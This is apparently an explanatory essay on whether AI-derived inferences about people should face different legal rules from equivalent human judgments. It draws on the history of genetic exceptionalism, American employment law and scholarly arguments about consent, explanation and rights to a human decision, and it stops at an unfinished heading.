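# Should AI-derived inferences be regulated differently from equivalent human judgments?

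## What is being compared: genetic information, human judgment and machine inference

Employers, insurers, lenders and public agencies draw conclusions about people from incomplete evidence. Computer models now draw many of these conclusions, and some legislatures have written rules that apply only when a machine does so. Scholars and lawmakers disagree about whether such rules make sense. Doctors, insurers and legislators had much the same dispute from the early 1990s over whether genetic information needed its own laws. The view that it did is called genetic exceptionalism.

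An AI-derived inference is a conclusion, score or prediction about a person that a model computes from data and that the person did not state. An equivalent human judgment is a conclusion that a human reaches about the same person, for the same purpose and with similar accuracy.

Suppose an employer comes to believe that a job candidate has a 20% chance of developing dementia before age 65. The same belief about the same candidate could come from three sources. The hiring manager might learn the result of a gene test the candidate once took. The manager might instead form an impression from an interview in which the candidate loses her train of thought twice and repeats a question. Or the firm might run a recording of the interview through a model that scores her voice.

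### Data, inference and decision

Each version of the story has three parts. The data are the gene variant, the lost thread or the audio file. The inference is the 20% risk of illness. The decision is whether to hire her. A legislature can regulate any of these. It can forbid the employer to buy gene test results, require risk scores to meet an accuracy standard, or forbid the employer to reject applicants because of a predicted illness.

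A genetic test seldom contains a prediction, though people tend to talk as if it did. Sarata (2008), in *Genetic Exceptionalism*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Some people with two copies never develop the disease, and some with none do. To give a carrier a percentage risk, somebody has to work out how often earlier carriers became ill. A voice model similarly bases its score on earlier speakers, so the genetic risk estimate and the voice score are both statistical predictions that differ mainly in the data they start from.

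A genetic prediction does not need a laboratory either, and a manager can make one from family history. Rothstein points out in *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism* that anyone who knows that a candidate's parent had Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, can infer that the candidate's own risk is 50%.

### What "equivalent" requires

Two sources are similarly accurate only if both give calibrated probabilities and they separate people who will develop an illness from those who won't to a similar degree. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted thing happens, so about 20 in 100 of the people who receive a 20% score should go on to develop the illness. For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates will develop early dementia (the figures are invented). A model gives 50 of them a score of 20% and the other 950 a score of about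 1%, and ten people in each group fall ill. A manager gives everyone a score of 2%. Both are calibrated, but the manager's scores don't distinguish higher-risk candidates from the rest.

An accurate inference can still leave uncertain whether a particular person will become ill. With the same figures, an employer who rejects all 50 people with a 20% score turns away 40 who will never develop the illness.

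The same-purpose condition matters because people can use the same estimate for different purposes. A neurologist who puts a patient's risk at 20% to plan care is making a different judgment from an employer who uses that figure in hiring. In the candidate's case, the purpose is hiring, whatever the source of the estimate.

Real managers do not produce a calibrated 20% estimate from noticing that someone lost the thread of a conversation. The example assumes the manager is that accurate so that only the source of the inference differs. If the only objection is that managers or voice models guess badly, it is an objection to inaccuracy and would apply to a bad guess from any source.

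Some machine inferences have no human equivalent. Models can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye specialists did not know how to do. A listener may notice hesitation in a candidate's speech, but cannot compare the timing of her pauses with those of thousands of earlier speakers. This problem arose first in genetics. *The law of genetic privacy* (Clayton, Evans and colleagues, 2019) explains that until recently people could learn about someone's genes only from visible traits and family history, so they could guess at eye-colour genes by looking at the eyes but could not detect a variant that slightly raises cholesterol. When no person could have drawn an inference, lawmakers have no human standard to apply to the machine.

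### Where genetic exceptionalism came from

The argument began with AIDS. When a test for HIV became available in 1985, people who tested positive could lose housing, work, insurance or medical care, and doctors had no effective treatment. Health officials still wanted people to take the test, hoping that those who knew their status would change their behaviour. To encourage them, according to *Implementing Routine HIV Testing*, policymakers recommended procedures that most medical tests lacked: specific consent (preferably written), counselling before the test and again with the result, and special confidentiality. By 1991 this approach was known as HIV exceptionalism. Once effective drugs existed, the special procedures began to look like obstacles to care, and in 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended routine testing that patients could decline, without separate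 written consent.

Scientists had begun the Human Genome Project to read all of human DNA, and they expected it to produce many tests for future illness. At the time, American health insurers set prices and refused cover according to risk. In May 1991 the project's working group on ethical, legal and social questions set up a Task Force on Genetic Information and Insurance, co-chaired by the bioethicist Thomas Murray and the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. According to Human Genome News' *Insurance Task Force Makes Recommendations* (1993), the task force's members included geneticists, lawyers, ethicists, and representatives of insurers and of people with disabilities.

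The Task Force on Genetic Information and Insurance set out to show how genetic information differed from other health information. "We failed," Murray recalls in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?*, explaining that the members took the arguments one by one and found none convincing. Their 1993 report, *Genetic Information and Health Insurance*, judged special protection for genetic information "unlikely to succeed" and recommended that no information about past, present or future health, genetic or otherwise, be used to deny anyone health coverage. The report did include one measure specific to genetics, which was that health insurers should consider a moratorium on using genetic tests in underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price, until everyone had basic coverage.

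Murray later coined the term "genetic exceptionalism" for the claim the group had rejected. He grouped the arguments for it into three concerns: that genes foretell the future, that they reveal facts about relatives, and that others will use them to discriminate. He thought all three concerns were real, but that none was enough to set genes apart. The term has been somewhat critical ever since, though Sarata uses it neutrally for the idea that genetic information is inherently unique and that the law should treat it differently.

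The task force did not persuade legislators. Sarata reports that by 2007, 48 states and the District of Columbia had restricted health insurers' use of genetic information. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which covers health insurance and employment. Clayton and colleagues note that its insurance provisions protect only people without symptoms. They attribute the choice to legislate on genes alone largely to politics, because such a law is narrower, and so easier to pass, than one covering all health information.

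An exceptionalist law sets special rules for one kind of information or one method of deciding. GINA does this for genetic information, and it applies whether a person or a machine does the reasoning. Most proposals about AI single out a method instead, often automated decisions, which a computer makes about a person with little or no human involvement, though each law draws the line differently. Laws on automated decisions apply whatever the reasoning is about, so the analogy between genes and machines is imperfect.

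### The candidate under American law

Rothstein explains that under the common law, American employers may gather whatever information about applicants they think relevant and use any selection criterion that no statute forbids. An applicant's protection therefore depends on which statute her case falls under.

If the 20% comes from a gene test, GINA protects her. Under the U.S. Code, an employer may not refuse to hire someone because of genetic information and, with a few exceptions, may not request, require or purchase it. The exceptions, such as learning of a family illness by accident, excuse only the acquisition, and the employer still may not use the information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015) explains that genetic information includes a person's own genetic tests, those of family members, and diseases that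 have appeared in family members. So if the manager hears that the candidate's mother had early dementia and rejects the candidate for that reason, GINA applies, even though no laboratory or computer was involved.

If the 20% comes from the manager's impression of her, the likeliest protection is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), but it probably doesn't cover her. The ADA covers people who have an impairment, have a record of one, or face discrimination because an employer regards them as having one. Courts have read the last category to require that the employer believe the person has the impairment now. In *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Company* (2019), a railway refused to hire a man with 33 years' experience at a Chicago railyard because it thought his weight put him at risk of sleep apnea, diabetes and heart disease. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals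 court, ruled for the railway because the company feared future illnesses and did not believe he had any of them yet. A month earlier, the Eleventh Circuit had read the law the same way in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. STME, LLC* (2019), where an employer fired a massage therapist before a trip to Ghana for fear that she would catch Ebola. On this reading, the ADA would apply if the manager rejected the candidate in the belief that she already had dementia, but not if the manager thought she might develop it in ten years.

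The *Shell* case also shows how much the candidate with the gene test depends on GINA for protection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had argued that the ADA protects a worker whose genetic profile shows a raised risk of colon cancer. The Seventh Circuit found no basis for that in the ADA. Without GINA, the ADA would not protect the candidate with the gene test, just as it does not protect the candidate who lost her thread.

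The voice score is the least settled of the three. GINA does not cover it, because a recording of speech is neither an analysis of DNA, RNA, proteins or the like nor a family history. The present-tense reading of the ADA is an obstacle to challenging a refusal based on future risk, as it is with the manager's impression. The timing of the test may help the candidate, however. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) says that an employer may not conduct a medical examination before making a conditional job offer, and defines one as a procedure or test that seeks information about a person's impairments or health. The definition does not depend on whether a doctor or a program does the testing. A model that looks for signs of dementia in an interview recording seems to fit. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model sold as a measure of "communication skills" that happens to mark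 down people with early signs of illness.

After making a conditional offer, the employer may require examinations, provided all entering employees in the job category take them. If an examination screens someone out because of a disability, the employer must show a business necessity, but a future disability might not count. New York City and a few states have added their own rules for automated hiring tools.

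Other laws apply if the voice score tracks something other than dementia. Voices change with age, so a model trained to detect dementia could give older speakers worse scores. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination, which means using a neutral-looking feature that is useful because it stands in for a trait the law forbids using. Managers also discriminate by proxy, knowingly or unknowingly.

### What special treatment can consist of

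"Special rules" can mean very different burdens. Applied to the voice score, the main forms are:

- a ban, under which the employer may not obtain the score, may not act on it, or both, as with genetic information under GINA;
- notice, so that the candidate knows before the interview that a model will score her voice;
- explanation, so that she learns afterwards what the model concluded and what drove the result;
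- human review, a requirement that a person check, or be able to overturn, an automated decision;
- correction, a right to have wrong data or a wrong conclusion put right;
- testing before use, in which the developer or employer must show that the scores are accurate, and accurate for different groups, before any candidate meets them.

Consent requirements often come with notice requirements. Under one of GINA's exceptions, an employer may monitor the effects of toxic substances on workers' genes if it gives written notice, tells each worker the results and, unless another law requires the monitoring, first obtains written authorization.

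Some of these forms suit predictions better than others. The candidate can show that the recording belongs to someone else, but staying healthy would not show that her 20% score was wrong, because four in five people with that score stay healthy. Correction works best on data, while the accuracy of an inference is easier to check across many people, as testing before use does. Only a ban removes even accurate information from the decision.

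### Three positions

People who compare machine inference with human judgment tend to take one of three positions. On the special-rules view, a machine's inference should carry legal duties that an equivalent human judgment does not, so the voice score would require notice or testing even where the manager's impression requires neither. On the same-rules view, the law should set the same requirements for an inference whoever or whatever made it, mostly through existing law. If it is wrong to reject the candidate over a possible future illness, it is wrong whether the prediction comes from a gene test, a hunch or a score. On the rules-by-use view, duties should depend on what an inference is used for and the harm it can do, so a dementia prediction would face strict rules in hiring and lighter ones in a study of how speech changes with age.

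## The case for special rules

Defenders of special rules for AI have to identify something about a machine's inference that an equivalent human judgment lacks, much as defenders of genetic laws had to identify something distinctive about genes. If machine inferences share the features that seemed to justify special treatment for genes, some of the same arguments could support special rules for AI.

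### From genes to machine inference

In the 1990s George Annas, Leonard Glantz and Patricia Roche of Boston University wrote a model Genetic Privacy Act. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Is genetic information truly 'exceptional'?*, they justified it by citing prediction, family ties and discrimination, the three concerns that Murray found insufficient. They supported the last by pointing to a history of people using genetics to stigmatise others. Lawrence Gostin, a health-law scholar, added that DNA identifies a person with certainty and stays the same for life.

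The argument about prediction applies most easily to machines. Annas and his colleagues called DNA a "coded probabilistic future diary", and a dementia score is also a probabilistic statement about the candidate's future, which she did not write and perhaps cannot read. But critics of genetic exceptionalism replied that smoking, skydiving or a positive hepatitis test also predicts a person's health, and the same reply applies to machines. Genetic and machine predictions are also merging. *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* describes models that combine the Huntington's mutation with brain scans, blood markers and clinical assessments to estimate when symptoms will begin. It is unclear whether a law on genetic information covers these estimates.

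Genetic information's link to relatives has only a loose parallel in AI inferences. A parent, sibling or child has a known chance of sharing an inherited variant, and Sarata notes that laboratories looking for a family's breast cancer mutation may have to test a relative who has the disease before they can interpret anyone else's result. The candidate's voice score gives no such fixed odds about her brother. The employer can score her only because thousands of strangers supplied recordings, though, and withholding her own would not have prevented this. Genetic risk estimates likewise depend on data from strangers.

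Inferences can change, unlike DNA. The candidate's score may change if she records another interview next year or the developer retrains the model. Writers on medical AI often treat changeability as the distinctive feature. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, reviewed 46 articles and found that commentators singled out these systems' capacity to keep learning, their potential to spread throughout health care and their opacity. In practice, however, developers had locked most of the systems that American regulators had approved by then, so those systems could not keep learning. The interview recording resembles DNA more than the score does, because a firm that keeps it can run a better model on it later, just as scientists may find sensitive information in genetic data that looked harmless when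 someone agreed to share it.

DNA also identifies people, and they leave it everywhere. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Is genetic information special?* mentions that saliva on a licked postage stamp can be useful to police. According to *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025), the US Department of Homeland Security has added more than 1.5 million people to the federal DNA database since 2020, most of them people of colour. A 20% risk score identifies nobody, because many people have the same score, but a voice recording may well identify the speaker, and someone can make one without the speaker's knowledge. Here again, the feature belongs to the data and not to the inference.

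The argument from past abuse is harder to apply to AI, because machine inference has no record comparable to that of human officials. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people under laws meant to stop the "unfit" from having children. Officials chose the victims from family histories, intelligence tests and personal impressions, decades before anyone could read DNA. That history is a reason to be wary of people who judge others' inborn worth, and it doesn't justify trusting human judges more than machines.

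Sarata defends the list by arguing that other medical information shares some of these features but little of it shares all of them. Machine inferences also share some. Gostin himself gave up the argument, concluding in 1999 with James Hodge that strict genetic protections threatened public goods and that no clear line separated genetic data from other health data. Murray suspected that genetic discrimination troubled people for another reason: it relied on facts about themselves that they could not control and might not know. That worry applies to the candidate with the voice score and underlies the argument about consent below.

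### What an argument for special rules has to show

Listing the features of AI inferences does not show that those features justify different rules. Heinrichs (2021), in *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism*, works out what would justify different treatment in a related debate, over whether performance-enhancing drugs raise moral concerns that other improvements do not. He imagines two letters from a school. In one, the school tells parents that their child's class will shrink from 30 pupils to 20 to help pupils concentrate. In the other, it says it will give every pupil a stimulant each morning for the same purpose. Heinrichs then supposes that the drug's costs and side effects match those of the smaller class, or that it has none. He thinks parents would still expect the school to ask for their consent to the drug, but not to the smaller class.

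Heinrichs argues that defenders of equal treatment must show that no extra concern arises when aims, risks and benefits are equal, while defenders of special treatment need only a few cases in which one does. Opponents of special treatment can still object that the concern comes from a wider property that drugs share with other things. Heinrichs could not think of a plausible property of this kind in medicine, but such properties are easier to find for machine inference.

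The fair comparison for the voice model is therefore an equally accurate manager who also relies on patterns. Suppose thirty years of interviews have taught him to predict reliably who will become ill, using small signs that he cannot fully describe. Any objection that applies equally to him is not specific to machines.

### Inference without consent

Many privacy rules rely on consent, the idea that a person decides what to tell and to whom. Inference bypasses that decision. A job candidate can agree to a recorded interview without mentioning her worries about her memory, or without having noticed any problem, and the employer can still infer the risk from the recording.

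Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and technology at Oxford, responded to this problem in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data protection law gives people a fair amount of control over the data they provide but much less over the conclusions companies draw from it. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences from big data analytics, which include those that damage privacy or reputation and those that are hard to verify but used for important decisions. The dementia score fits both descriptions. Before using it, the employer would have to explain why speech is an acceptable basis for conclusions about health, why dementia risk is relevant to this job and acceptable to consider in hiring, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The candidate could challenge the inference afterwards. The proposal would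 not restore her power to keep the information to herself, since an employer with a good justification could draw the inference against her wishes.

Critics can reply that people have always inferred things that others would rather keep private. A colleague may guess that a woman is pregnant because she refused a drink, and nobody thinks the colleague needed permission. If it is reasonable to require an employer to justify the basis, relevance and reliability of a score, it seems just as reasonable to require the same justification for a manager's conclusion that someone will develop dementia.

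If a manager is as accurate as the model, he learns the same secret about the candidate. But in ordinary life, she can anticipate what a person will notice. She knows that interviewers hear repeated questions, so she can prepare for that, but she cannot rehearse the length of her pauses, which a model can measure. This difference exists between most managers and most models, but it disappears if the firm quietly puts a neurologist on the interview panel, which many people would find just as underhand. The candidate can fairly object to covert testing by a person or a model, in which an employer deliberately looks for facts that she did not expect an interview to reveal.

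American employment law already makes a similar distinction in GINA's exception for accidental discoveries and the EEOC's limits on medical examinations. A rule against covert testing would apply to many voice models but few managers, even if it did not mention AI.

### People whom the rule does not fit

A model that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular person, and its user usually cannot tell which person. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, describe several ways this happens. The training data may include few people like that person, or may come from a different population. The model may be too simple to capture what distinguishes the person. It may also lack a relevant fact, as when a candidate pauses because she is speaking her second language and the model receives only the sound.

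The computer scientists Cen and Raghavan propose that when a decision could do serious harm, the decider should presume that the person is an exception to the rule, and may harm her only when sufficiently confident that she is not. The confidence required depends on the harm, so the decider must assess the harm first. The decider must then consider individualization, which is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. More information usually helps, but as a model matches on more details, fewer earlier people resemble her and the model has less evidence.

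The remaining part is uncertainty. Better data can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but it cannot remove uncertainty about things that have not happened yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used every fact available at birth would not justify confinement, because too much of the child's life is still undetermined.

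An employer who rejected the candidate on the voice score alone would probably violate the right, even if she later fell ill, because the harm is serious and the score leaves so much doubt. Whether a decider violates the right depends on whether they had good enough grounds at the time, not on whether the decision turns out to be correct. Cen and Raghavan illustrate this with a rule that tosses a coin, which will be correct about some defendants even though no court should use it to sentence anyone.

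Cen and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received six years in prison and five of supervision after the sentencing court consulted a commercial risk score whose method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge to the sentence, partly because using gender made the score more accurate and partly because he could have checked or disputed the information that went into it. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average, so it could not show that the score was suitable for Loomis.

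Cen and Raghavan concede that humans generalise too, but argue that a machine can repeat one mistake across many decisions and that its failures are counterintuitive, since a tiny change in the input can sometimes reverse a prediction. They also note that a judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as a defendant's dependants, while most models accept only fixed inputs. This was a fair description of models in 2022, but today's language models can read a candidate's explanation in her own words.

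Cen and Raghavan's main legal precedent concerns a rule that legislators wrote and no computer applied. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because they left no room to consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime. The pattern-reading manager also applies a rule without looking at the person if he turns away everyone who seems to have a 20% risk, and the candidate he rejects has the same complaint. The right to be an exception seems a good one to have against any decision-maker who relies on averages. Cen and Raghavan can justify limiting it to data-driven rules only if their claims about repetition and intuition are empirically true.

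### A decider who can answer for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas considers whether AI could replace appeal judges. He argues that litigants would lose something even if its rulings were as correct as a judge's. In his view, the rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them, and a decision-maker without that ability cannot fully respect it in others.

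Part of the loss is that litigants may not get an adequate explanation. The developer may keep the workings of a system secret or may not understand them, and an explanation may be too technical for the litigant to follow. Even a clear explanation can be of the wrong kind. One model learned to tell wolves from huskies well, but it did so by detecting snow in the picture rather than features of the animals. The program Lex Machina predicts the outcome of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions may be accurate, but it does not apply patent law. A system could also produce a good legal justification that played no part in its decision, so a litigant who received one could not know that the court ruled as it did because of the law.

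Tasioulas also values answerability. A human judge commits to following the law and to a particular ruling, and can take responsibility for both. He thinks this matters even to people who lose, and cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's report that offenders preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. He also values reciprocity, meaning that each side in a trial recognises the other as someone who can reason. He thinks an AI judge would resemble the doctor in Plato's *Laws* who prescribes to slaves without listening or explaining, rather than the one who treats free citizens as partners in their cure.

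Eugene Volokh, a law professor, replies that only the results matter. He would in principle let an AI judge cases if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, notes how much human judges vary. In a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An algorithm gives the same answer to the same application. A defender of AI judges can add that people still answer for the system, because they designed it and chose to use it. Tasioulas accepts this last point but distinguishes general responsibility for a system from taking responsibility for a decision about one person. He leaves open how much the second kind of responsibility should weigh against better decisions.

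Tasioulas grants that the machine's rulings are equally good, so the stipulation of equal accuracy doesn't weaken his argument. The stipulation about patterns does. If the manager explains that people who talk like the candidate tend to become ill, he has reported a correlation, much like the snow behind the huskies. He may well explain nothing, because American employers generally don't owe rejected applicants reasons. A judge does owe reasons, and much of Tasioulas's case depends on that. Still, whether or not the manager reasons well, the candidate's lawyer can question him, his employer can discipline him, and he can come to regret what he did.

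This difference between the manager and the model matters more for decisions than for inferences. A judge who relies on a blood-alcohol reading is still answerable for the verdict, so the instrument does not need to be. If the manager reads the voice score, weighs it against what he knows of the candidate and takes responsibility for the outcome, most of Tasioulas's objection no longer applies. It applies again if he approves whatever the model recommends. Tasioulas's argument therefore supports requiring a responsible person for important decisions, but gives little reason to forbid a model from estimating the candidate's risk.

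### What it means to be singled out

In 2003 the American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman considered whether genetic discrimination calls for its own laws. She concentrated on the argument that treating people differently because of their genes expresses something morally objectionable. Seating pupils by surname and seating them by race both sort children by a trait they did not choose, but because of how people have used racial distinctions, seating by race implies that some of the children are worth less. In Hellman's later general account, a distinction is wrong when it demeans people. To demean them, it must convey that they deserve less concern or respect, and whoever draws it must have some power over them. An employer who rejects carriers of a gene has that power, and the rejection conveys that message because of the history of eugenics.

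Someone could make a similar case about AI. When a firm lets software judge an applicant, it may convey that she was not worth a person's time, or that she is only a data point.

Even genes may not have the meaning for the public that the argument assumes. Sarata describes a 2007 study in which 46 members of an American health plan discussed genetic information in focus groups and, broadly, did not think it inherently different from other medical information. In another study, patients with genetic and non-genetic conditions said that information such as abortion history, mental illness, drug use and HIV status should get special protection. Clayton and colleagues add that separate laws can make genes seem more important than they are and increase the stigma of genetic disorders. Special rules for machine inference could likewise encourage people to think that a score reveals more about them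 than it does.

Hellman's account does not depend on accuracy, so a correct inference can still demean. But much of an inference's meaning seems to come from the trait inferred and the history of its use. Rejecting a candidate because she is predicted to develop dementia sends much the same message whether the prediction came from software or from a manager who thought she seemed confused. The manager's judgment might be more insulting, because he looked at her and drew that conclusion himself. Automation also does not always express disrespect. Students who know that a machine marks every paper by the same standard may feel more fairly treated than students marked by a teacher who knows them.

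Delegating judgments to a machine can demean people when only some of them are judged that way. If a firm interviews graduates of a few universities in person and sends everyone else to the voice model, the second group can reasonably infer that the firm ranks them lower. They would have the same complaint if the firm sent them to a junior clerk with a checklist. The implied ranking could fade if firms used machines to screen every applicant, including those for senior posts.

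## The case for the same rules

A candidate who loses a job because of the voice model could make most of the same complaints about an equally accurate manager who relies on patterns. Supporters of the same rules conclude that the law should address the complaint itself, whether a person or a model caused it. Murray made the same argument about genes.

### Murray's argument about genes

In a 1997 essay, *Genetic Exceptionalism and "Future Diaries"*, Murray looked for each supposedly special feature of genetic information in the rest of a medical record. Like genes, a high cholesterol level can predict illness. A tuberculosis diagnosis can also reveal something about relatives, because the people who live with the patient may have caught it. Insurers and employers might discriminate over genes, but they already discriminated over other facts about health.

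American insurers defended that discrimination by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that people should pay according to the claims they are likely to make. Murray thinks this is reasonable for fire insurance, since a careless shop owner with a history of small fires should pay more than a careful one. He finds it heartless in health insurance, where the people most likely to need treatment have the most trouble getting coverage. His objection applies whatever the cause of an illness, but a law that only stops insurers from using genetic tests does not help someone whose illness came from an infection.

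Murray also worried that separate laws would encourage genetic determinism, the belief that genes fix a person's fate. Many people already thought of genes as mysterious and powerful. He argued that the more often scholars and lawmakers repeated that genetic information was unlike anything else in a medical record, the more they reinforced determinism. He noticed that even Annas and his colleagues had hedged, writing that genetic information deserved unique protection "to the extent that we accord special status to our genes". That wording suggests that people give genes this status and could choose not to.

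In 2019, Murray still thought nothing about genetic information put it in a legal or moral category of its own, but he agreed with critics who wanted to retire the term "genetic exceptionalism". He thought the term had helped to counter exaggerated fears but was no longer useful because people had used it in contradictory ways. He now preferred to say that genetic information resembles other information in some ways and differs in others, and that the purpose determines whether the similarities or the differences matter more. If doctors find a mutation in a newborn that raises the risk of breast cancer, the family link is important because the mother may carry the mutation too. The link matters much less when an insurer is deciding whether to pay for that person's cancer treatment.

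### The same steps for machines

According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), the European Commission justified a single set of rules for high-risk AI systems by citing their opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, continuous adaptation and unpredictability, and dependence on data. Human decision-makers have these features too. An interviewer cannot fully explain an impression, changes his standards as he meets more people, and may react differently to the same candidate on another day. His judgments also depend on the candidates he happens to have met.

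Finding a human counterpart for each feature does not show that both have it to the same degree. A cholesterol test and the Huntington's mutation both predict illness, but the mutation does so with far more certainty. Murray's method shows that a feature is not unique to genes or machines. Deciding whether machines have so much more of it that a law written for people no longer works requires evidence about that particular feature.

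Murray feared that special laws would make people think too highly of genetic information, while Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, fears that special rules for AI would make people think too little of it. He told Reuters that holding algorithms to a higher standard than human decisions implies that algorithms are less trustworthy, and "would only serve to stigmatize and discourage AI use". Castro offered no evidence for this prediction. Special rules might instead make people think too highly of AI, or reassure them enough that they use it more.

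### Do people misjudge machines?

In *Robophobia*, law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that people are already biased against non-human decision-makers and that this bias does harm. He thinks some laws and policies contain the same bias and that lawmakers should correct for it. In his view, they should ask whether an algorithm does better than the current method, not whether it has flaws.

Much of his evidence comes from medicine. In the studies he cites, patients preferred a human provider even after researchers told them the human was less effective, and some would pay much more for one. In another study, participants thought doctors who used computerised aids were worse at diagnosis than doctors who relied on experience, despite evidence to the contrary. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl campaigned for statistical tables in place of clinicians' intuition. Later reviews across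 many fields supported him, but doctors still tend to trust their intuition more.

These findings show a preference for humans, which is not always a mistake. Woods accepts that some patients may benefit from a doctor who treats them with warmth and respect. But he argues that relying on human doctors also has drawbacks, and cites a study in which algorithms spotted diseases that doctors had missed on underserved patients' X-rays.

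Woods's examples from the roads are weaker. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down, but made no policy change in response to the deaths of 1,010 people in crashes with human drivers there that year. The governor's reaction was not obviously irrational, because people drove tens of billions of miles in Arizona that year, while Uber's test cars had covered only a few million in total. Woods also compares Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles, recorded with its driver-assistance features on, with a national average of one per 492,000, but drivers use those features mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone.

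Woods acknowledges that badly designed algorithms can worsen racial inequality and that people sometimes rely on machines too much, a problem researchers have since studied in experiments on human review. So a lawmaker who assumed that people always trust machines too little would make mistakes too. Woods's test, whether the machine does better than the current method, avoids that assumption but requires measuring how well both perform.

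### What an unequal rule can cost

Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 8 of every 100 qualified applicants, and its staff used to wrongly refuse 12 (the figures are invented). A legislature then requires audits, notices and appeals for decisions by models but not for decisions by staff. If the expense drives the lender back to using staff, 4 more of every 100 qualified applicants will be wrongly refused. They will also have no complaint under the new law, because it covers only decisions by models.

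Something similar happened in Flint, Michigan, though no law required it. Aziz Huq recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that in 2018, under pressure from the community, the city gave up a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at identifying defective water pipes and went back to human decisions. Residents had reasons for distrust, since officials had earlier assured them that their water was safe, but the city then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

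The loan example assumes that every lender goes back to staff, but some might keep the model and improve it to pass the audit. If a share *s* of equally large lenders goes back, and the rest cut their models' wrongful refusals by *r* per 100, the overall change in wrongful refusals per 100 is 4*s* − *r*(1 − *s*). Suppose a quarter of lenders go back and the others cut the figure from 8 to 6. The lenders who go back add 1 wrongful refusal per 100 overall and the others remove 1.5, so the rule reduces wrongful refusals by 0.5 per 100. With the same improvement in the models, the rule increases wrongful refusals if more than a third of lenders go back.

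The totals also don't show which applicants are refused. Suppose 25 of the 100 qualified applicants belong to a minority. The staff might wrongly refuse 3 of those 25 and 9 of the other 75, which is 12% of each group. The model might wrongly refuse 5 of the 25 and 3 of the 75, which is 20% and 4%. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but it wrongly refuses minority applicants at five times the rate of the others, and more often than the staff did. Those applicants would have good reason to prefer the staff.

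A count of wrongful refusals also leaves out the unqualified people who get loans they cannot repay. A lender could eliminate wrongful refusals by approving everyone. And if applicants can persuade a loan officer to correct half of the staff's 12 mistakes per 100 but none of the model's 8, the staff end up with fewer uncorrected mistakes than the model, 6 per 100 compared with 8.

A legislature would struggle to learn the figures of 8 and 12, because lenders do not usually find out whether a person they refused would have repaid. If it did have them, they would be a reason to examine the staff at least as closely as the model, since the staff make more mistakes, but not a reason to exempt the model from scrutiny.

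### What could justify a right to a human decision

A right to a human decision is a strong form of treating AI and human judgments differently. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq thinks American law is moving the same way. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score but not treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community.

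Huq considers four reasons for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it in general. One is accuracy across the whole population, which supports human decisions only where humans are more accurate. In the loan example, the model is more accurate.

A right might instead protect a person's interest in taking part in the decision and hearing reasons for it. A rejected job candidate often gets neither from a human employer. Where a law guarantees a hearing, as in many court cases, it can do so whatever tools the judge uses.

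Another possible reason is that a machine's decision is not properly reasoned or does not treat the person as an individual. Cen and Raghavan's complaint about averages is an example, but as noted earlier, it is not specific to machines. The remaining reason is harm to people other than the person judged. A system may affect a whole community, but one person's right to opt out would do little to prevent that.

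Huq also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks. People choose the data, the outcome to predict and the point at which a score leads to a refusal. He suggests that because people always take part at some stage, the dispute is really about when they do.

He prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, to a right to a human decision. He expects it to address most worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. He must therefore mean more by "well-calibrated" than calibration in the narrow sense, which even the manager with the uniform 2% scores achieved. A court would also need to examine how well the scores distinguish between people and how errors are distributed across groups.

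Huq's right would have helped Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. An employee found the mistake only after taking the trouble to check. Taylor needed an accurate decision and a way to challenge a wrong one. A careless clerk could have mixed up the same records, and a right to a human decision would not have protected her from that error.

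Huq's argument still has two limits. In 2020, he thought machine decisions suited cases that officials handle in large numbers with good records of past outcomes, such as welfare, hiring and bail. Language models can now give opinions on unusual cases that have no such records, but without records nobody can check whether the opinions are calibrated. The right he proposes also covers only machine decisions. A consistent supporter of the same rules would ask why Taylor should have a right to a well-calibrated decision from a program but not from a clerk.

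### Whether existing law already copes

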